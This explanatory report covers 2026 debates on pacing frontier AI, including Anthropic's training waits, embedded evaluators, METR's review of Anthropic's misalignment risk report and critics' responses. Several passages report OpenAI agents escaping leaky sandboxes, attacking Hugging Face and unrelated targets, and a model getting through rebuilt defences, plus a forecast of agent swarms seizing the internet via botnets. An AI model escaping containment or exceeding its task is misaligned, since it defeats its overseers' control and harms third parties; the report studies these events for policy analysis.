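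Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it immediately. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, on top of dozens who had already moved, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company has not promised to keep them.

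Amodei proposes a legislated wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the voluntary wait of 14 days hopelessly short. If six more generations of Claude led to an AI that Anthropic could not stop, six of these waits would add up to 84 days.

Even that figure is generous, as Häggström recognises, because it assumes that research stops during each wait. In fact, staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their research b times as fast as the old one does, then a wait of w days costs them

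w × (1 − 1/b)

days of progress at the new speed.

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.8 times | 6 days | 27 days | 40 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

The middle row uses the speed-up METR measured in a pilot experiment when programmers had Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6. At that rate, the 14-day wait would delay Anthropic by about six days per generation, or 37 days over six generations. Anthropic released frontier models on 1 September and 9 November, 69 days apart. If it finished training models at similar intervals, the longer, 90-day wait would keep its research permanently at least one generation behind its best model.

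The wait would be hard to enforce from outside. Staff would have to separate capabilities research from safety research, although a better way to train a model to follow instructions may serve both. A wait that binds only the leader can also raise global risk if a follower keeps racing, as in Gan's model. This is a good reason to want the rule to cover every frontier company, as Amodei does, but it does not make the 14-day wait a large concession.

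The six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice, but it may not put the next model six weeks behind in ability. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait. If methods became three times as efficient each year, six weeks of improvement would let the same chips do about 14% more. The company can also use the idle chips for other experiments. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, Parekh notes, though a single day's price is a poor measure of what a delay will cost.

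### Limiting an ability instead of the pace

A developer can also try to leave out a dangerous skill without slowing down. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%.

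The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it erased only about a sixth of the gain over Moonshot's previous model, and the finished model was still far better at hacking than the previous one. This is probably because much of the skill comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The company then published the weights, so others can train the model on the removed material.

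Moonshot's choice is still useful evidence about incentives. A Chinese company competing with richer American rivals accepted a lower score on a test that customers may care about, apparently without being ordered to. It could accept the loss because only one skill was affected, whereas a pause delays every skill, including those that customers pay for.

### Letting outsiders in

Until recently, outside testers had little time to examine a model. The blogger miclchen found in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that METR had two weeks to test one OpenAI model in November 2025 and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Testers with a week can find a dangerous ability but cannot learn much about how a company trains and monitors its models.

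OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first four embedded evaluators. They will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and what the evaluators may publish. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. These arrangements are only weeks old, so it is not yet clear whether evaluators can change a decision that a company wants to make.

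Anthropic argued in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an outside group with unusual access, assessed that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

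METR's reasoning implies that the reassurance is temporary. If the main protection is that models are weak, each more capable model removes some of it, and a July assessment provides little evidence about a model trained in November. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR could correct the impression left by the public report, but it had no power to delay the next model.

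### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees talking to them frankly. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

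The messages and information at issue are not public, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Both sides could be partly right. An employee may break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important, and a company has legitimate secrets to protect. Whatever happened, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders. That matters because an embedded evaluator may not know which documents to ask for unless an employee points to them. Clear rules about what employees may disclose would help, if employees trust the company to apply them fairly.

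### Why one company cannot slow the others

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. Companies build AI and make the decisions about it, while evaluators can examine it and give warnings. Governments can stop a company, but only within their own borders. Each company can therefore slow its own work but not the others', so all of them may go faster than any of them thinks wise.

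Financial commitments add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. Many of these agreements run for years, and a company that stops training still has to pay for the chips, so it will look for other ways to use them.

The paper asks companies to publish who can stop a project, but does not ask anyone to slow down. It requires a credible answer to include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. OpenAI's rule for pausing a run meets some of these requirements. It has a date and a 30-minute limit, and September's incident tested it. But the rule assigns the decision to teams rather than a named person, and the incident showed that the automatic stop did not work. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard an untried stop as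 "a claim, not a fact", so they would count that discovery as progress.

They also want protection for the person who says no. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. The dispute at OpenAI shows that AI companies are far from having an arrangement that everyone involved would recognise as equivalent.

A company can publish its rules quickly and without revealing anything about its technology to rivals, so publication is a realistic first step, but it does not change the race between companies. OpenAI accepts that more is necessary, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the leading companies, combined with government measures that change their incentives.

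### Whether any of this slowed progress

The pauses almost certainly delayed some projects. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research", although it has an interest in making its caution look like a big sacrifice. Its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, about two months after GPT-6 Astra and 47 days after training resumed, which is fast by earlier standards. The model might have come out sooner without the halt, but the release date alone is not enough to tell.

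Public measures of ability are too imprecise to detect delays this short. The two OpenAI pauses did not stop all progress, but even if they had done so for 25 days, OpenAI's time horizon on METR's measure would be only about 15% shorter, assuming that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Six weeks without progress at Anthropic would make its horizon about 23% shorter. The error in METR's estimates for recent models is much larger than either difference.

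Progress is also uneven. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model jumped far ahead of the previous trend. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. One such advance can add more progress than a pause of several weeks delays, so a delayed model may still appear ahead of the trend.

A delay at one company may not delay the frontier. If OpenAI stops for two weeks while Anthropic has an equally capable model, customers can still buy that model and rivals can still learn from it. The frontier slows only if the leading companies slow together, or if the one that stops was about to make an advance the others could not match.

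Better evidence would start with each company's schedule, recorded before the pause. Researchers could then compare planned and actual dates for each training run, and see how much compute the company moved to other work. They would also need internal models' scores on a fixed set of tests before and after the pause, with the same figures from a rival that kept going. Companies will not publish most of this, but embedded evaluators could examine it in confidence and report the length of the delay. Anthropic's next model is the best opportunity so far, because the company has announced that pretraining will move from November to January at the earliest. An evaluator could check whether it starts then, how the chips are used in the meantime, and how much of the lost time Anthropic later makes up.

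## How researchers have received calls to slow AI

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic now say that AI should advance more slowly. In 2023, neither supported an open letter that asked their companies to pause. Since then, supporters of a slowdown have changed their request several times, and researchers have criticised each version both for going too far and for not going far enough.

### Four appeals

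| Appeal | Request | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000 people, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Over 50,000 people, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton |
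| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build the tools for pacing | 1,134 employees of AI companies at first, and 1,386 by mid-September |
| Essays, September and November 2026 | Slower gains in capability, through laws and international coordination | Dario Amodei |

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter. Besides the pause, its signatories wanted independent audits, tracking of large computing clusters and public money for safety research. Eliezer Yudkowsky called the request too weak because making AI safe might take decades. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies AI's social harms, thought the letter promoted a science-fiction scenario instead of addressing problems AI was already causing. Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, called a six-month moratorium a terrible idea and objected to governments halting a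 technology they did not understand. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and neither OpenAI nor any other leading company paused.

The 2025 statement set conditions instead of a six-month limit, which answered the objection that six months would achieve little. It did not specify who would decide when scientists had agreed. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Prince Harry, but not Altman or Amodei.

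AI companies' own staff signed the 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). It was easier for companies to support because it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

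The signatories' comments show that they wanted different things, so the number of signatures does not measure how many people want AI to slow down now. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge matters if the race is a stag hunt, in which each side will hold back only if it expects the others to. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, supported an international effort but warned that implementing it badly could make things worse.

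The letter also did not settle what pacing would involve. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers a pause a blunder because AI progress would later resume in worse circumstances. He finds it more sensible to adjust the speed of progress to what institutions can handle, but complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. He still expects governments to try pacing, and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has designed a good one.

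### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him to call for a slowdown. He worries that within six to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

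1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compares studying the dangers of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

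This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it doesn't cover the other uses of a pause. The 2023 signatories also wanted auditors and a way to track large computing clusters, and governments could have started on both without waiting for better models. Amodei himself now says that society needs time for public debate.

### Five principles for a law

In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

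1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test every frontier model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
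4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. To keep China from catching up, he would combine these rules with tighter controls on chip exports, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection against theft and distillation.

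Amodei still rejects a full stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build AI safely. The first reason is a strong argument against an American halt that China ignores, but a weaker one against the halt MIRI proposes, which both countries could verify. His harshest critics disagree most with his belief that developers can build AI safely.

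### Critics who want a halt

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the 2023 letter, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was suggesting 50 kilometres an hour, whereas Häggström considered stopping the only safe choice. After the November essay, he raised the figure to 85.

Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, wants a legal ban on superintelligent AI. Miotti argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". MIRI's draft treaty has the same aim.

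The AI Futures Project accepts parts of Amodei's plan but wants to start with a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a deal. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

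The main disagreement is about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a large difference. Lifland expects it to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so he does not think a domestic slowdown could be enough. Nobody can reliably measure how close safety research is to succeeding, so neither estimate has much evidence behind it.

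Lifland's group used its forecasting model to estimate how much time Amodei's proposals would gain. A 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to five months. Both delays are less than half a year, although a regulator could lengthen the wait and Amodei's fifth principle might add more time.

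In the same model, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would cause a delay of about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept it up throughout the acceleration. Postponing its next pretraining run by six weeks would cause a delay of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The model failed to predict the recent acceleration, so its ranking of the measures is more useful than the exact delays.

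Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attacks the strategy behind Anthropic. Amodei hopes to create a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes its rivals to copy its safety practices. He says this works partly through hiring, because other companies become more interested in a practice when recruits say they chose Anthropic for it. But he admits that the strategy works best for the leader, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's practices far from adequate, so he thinks the gain from spreading them does not justify the faster race.

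### Who should be in charge

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and believes that Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he objects to letting companies design their own supervision.

Karpf concentrates on embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers did, the evaluators would depend on the company they were judging. If they earned a fifth as much as the engineers working beside them, many would eventually apply for engineering jobs. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the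 fraud at its client Enron.

METR's harsh review of Anthropic's risk report suggests that access has not so far made METR uncritical, but Anthropic gave that access voluntarily and can withdraw it.

Karpf also accuses Amodei of trusting the industry to regulate itself. This accusation was already doubtful in September, when Amodei asked governments to make other companies admit evaluators, and it is harder to defend after November. Stanton quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection could endanger the public. A law with Amodei's five principles would give officials the power that Karpf finds missing. Karpf's worry about pay would remain, because a government agency would also struggle to match salaries at AI companies.

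The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier Amodei essay, raises a similar objection about relations between countries, arguing that a group of democracies cannot govern a risk to everyone. It recommends a United Nations process in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central part in setting testing standards. This would give more countries a say, but the United States and China would still have to accept the inspections.

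### Researchers who reject the premise

Yann LeCun is the most prominent researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated. In an October interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called the recent incidents "totally preventable". He said OpenAI's agents did what people had asked them to do, but the sandboxes (closed environments) meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He called Amodei "deluded" and blamed much of the fear on effective altruism, a movement that takes extreme risks from AI seriously.

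LeCun is probably right that better engineering would have prevented the July attack. But a flawed sandbox doesn't explain why the agents, once out, attacked targets unrelated to their task. OpenAI also rebuilt its defences in August, and a model got through them in September. If both incidents were preventable, one of the world's richest AI companies failed twice to prevent them, which is an argument for outside supervision even if superintelligence is far away.

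Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, reports that LeCun also accuses Amodei of exaggerating the dangers of AI so that governments will outlaw open models. Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban. Still, a rule that let the government block any dangerous model would probably be harder on open-weight developers, who cannot recall a model after publishing it.

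Other critics doubt that "AI" is a useful category. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that the linguist Emily Bender wrote with Gebru and others, warned that language models put together plausible text without understanding it, and that large ones cause environmental and social harm. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says it began as a way to attract funding in the 1950s and now covers programs as different as chess engines, translation software and systems that supposedly recognise criminals from their faces. In her view, grouping these programs together makes it easier to sell them all as one powerful machine.

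On this view, a plan to slow "AI" accepts the industry's account of its products. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, also reject the compromise position that "AI" does harm but can be used responsibly. They argue that people may have a real need for medical advice, but that this does not make a text generator a good way to provide it.

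Bender's warning about the word is useful when a company cites success in one kind of system to sell another. It is a weaker objection to the narrower proposals, which concern frontier models, because one such model can now translate, program and help prove theorems. The complaint about neglected harms is also separate from whether larger dangers exist. Slowing frontier development would not help a person whom existing software has wrongly identified as a criminal, and rules against that software would not stop an AI agent from escaping its sandbox. Lawmakers could address both problems, though they have limited time and attention.

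### The reaction in China

Chinese officials treated Amodei's September essay as an attempt to protect America's lead. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing called the appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance.

Amodei's own text gives them reason to be suspicious. He wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without sacrificing the US lead, and that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. His plan would slow American companies but also deny chips to Chinese ones, so a Chinese government that accepted it would be agreeing to stay behind.

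The risks could still be real even if the motive is American, and an escaped agent could damage Chinese networks as easily as American ones. The two governments agree on some points. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires much less trust than a limit on development, because neither side gives up any capability.

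China's position also reflects its industry. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) notes that China encourages open models, whereas the largest American companies mostly keep their weights private. Rules that restrict access to weights would therefore suit American companies better.

### "The missing quadrant"

Most of these arguments assume that the speed of AI research determines how quickly society changes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, dispute this. Their essay announces a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and starts from four claims:

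- Advanced AI is a transformative technology that could bring broad benefits.
- How fast people and organisations can change will limit the pace of its effects more than its capabilities will.
- Institutions provide stability but need serious reform.
- Society needs many defences against AI's risks, and the most neglected is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

Kapoor and colleagues sort views in the debate along two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Many AI executives hold this view, as do some of their fiercest critics, who see slowing AI capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. People who take only the obstacles seriously treat present professions and rules as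 fixed and try to limit the use of AI. As an example, Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Kapoor and colleagues describe the "missing quadrant" as the position that takes both AI's potential and the practical obstacles seriously. In medicine, for example, some people predict that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, while others answer that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but think the useful work starts with questions about how to address it, such as whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing.

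Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. If AI made discovery ten times as fast, the total would fall only from ten years to 7.3. If reforms also halved the testing time, the total would fall to 3.8 years. In this example, the reforms save more time than the AI does, but a regulator that shortened trials carelessly would expose more patients to harm.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and powerful models to remain widely available. They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, so they doubt forecasts based on the checkable ones. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal.

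Employment records fit this view fairly well, because AI has learned many tasks without yet replacing most of the people who do them. The argument is weaker for dangers that arise before anyone adopts a product. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, without any hospital, court or employer first having to change its habits. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research with little outside approval. Slow institutions would protect people from these dangers only if they included strong defences, so the essay's position depends heavily on resilience. Better security at Hugging Face would have helped in July. The missing quadrant leaves to future research whether defenders can keep up with much more capable agents.

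### The charge of self-interest

Amodei published his September essay weeks before Anthropic was expected to sell shares to the public. Geo News reports that the entrepreneur Brian Roemmele called it "the IPO story in essay form" because it presented Anthropic as the responsible company to invest in. Several technology investors accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that would keep it ahead of competitors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, suggested that its real fear was lawsuits after a damaging cyberattack.

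These motives could explain the timing, and why Amodei wants other companies to adopt practices that Anthropic already has. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) concludes that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned.

Sacks's explanation fits less well with the November essay, which opposes any weakening of liability. A company that mainly feared lawsuits would have asked for protection from them. One company's interests also don't easily explain the wider support, since Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all backed Amodei's call although Anthropic is their rival. A slowdown could help a leading company keep its position or a trailing one catch up, so self-interest could explain support from either and is weak evidence about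 whether the danger is real.

Opponents of a slowdown have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, told AI developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). LeCun's new company is developing an alternative to the models that Anthropic sells.

Self-interest makes a warning about AI weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. An executive would warn about it 90% of the time if it were dangerous, but also 60% of the time if it were not, because the warning helps to sell shares. Hearing the executive's warning should then raise the reader's estimate only to 27%. If a person with nothing to gain were just as likely to warn of a real danger but would give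 a false warning only 10% of the time, that person's warning should raise the estimate to 69%.

Self-interest is a reason to discount claims that people must take on trust, such as Amodei's forecast about a botnet, but not arguments that others can check. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, and anyone can examine the reasoning about why companies race. Some of the people giving warnings also have less to gain. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies in September of lax security and of "gambling with our lives". He may have other motives, but he is unlikely to be trying to promote Anthropic's shares.

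### Who changed their minds

Amodei's change of position is the best documented. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wanted those institutions to move faster, and by September he also wanted AI to slow down. Both of his stated reasons are events that critics can examine for themselves.

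Altman, who had criticised the 2023 letter, also changed his position. In September 2026 he wrote that he agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI, according to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He said pacing had dominated recent discussions inside the company, which had by then paused some training after the Hugging Face attack.

John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar that he had been inclined to dismiss the calls for a slowdown as a performance. After hearing that neither the US nor the Chinese government wanted to slow down, he decided that it hardly mattered whether the companies were sincere. He now compares the situation to the nuclear arms race and thinks that restrictions will hold only if both governments and the main companies negotiate them together.

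Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis more than their conclusion. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, offered an alternative to the vision of AI as a potential superintelligence and compared AI to electricity and the internet. Their 2026 essay with Bommasani says more about rapid progress and recursive self-improvement but keeps the earlier claim that society adapts slowly. LeCun and Häggström have not changed their positions. The incidents that persuaded Amodei to slow down strengthened LeCun's belief that the companies are bad at security and Häggström's belief that they should stop.
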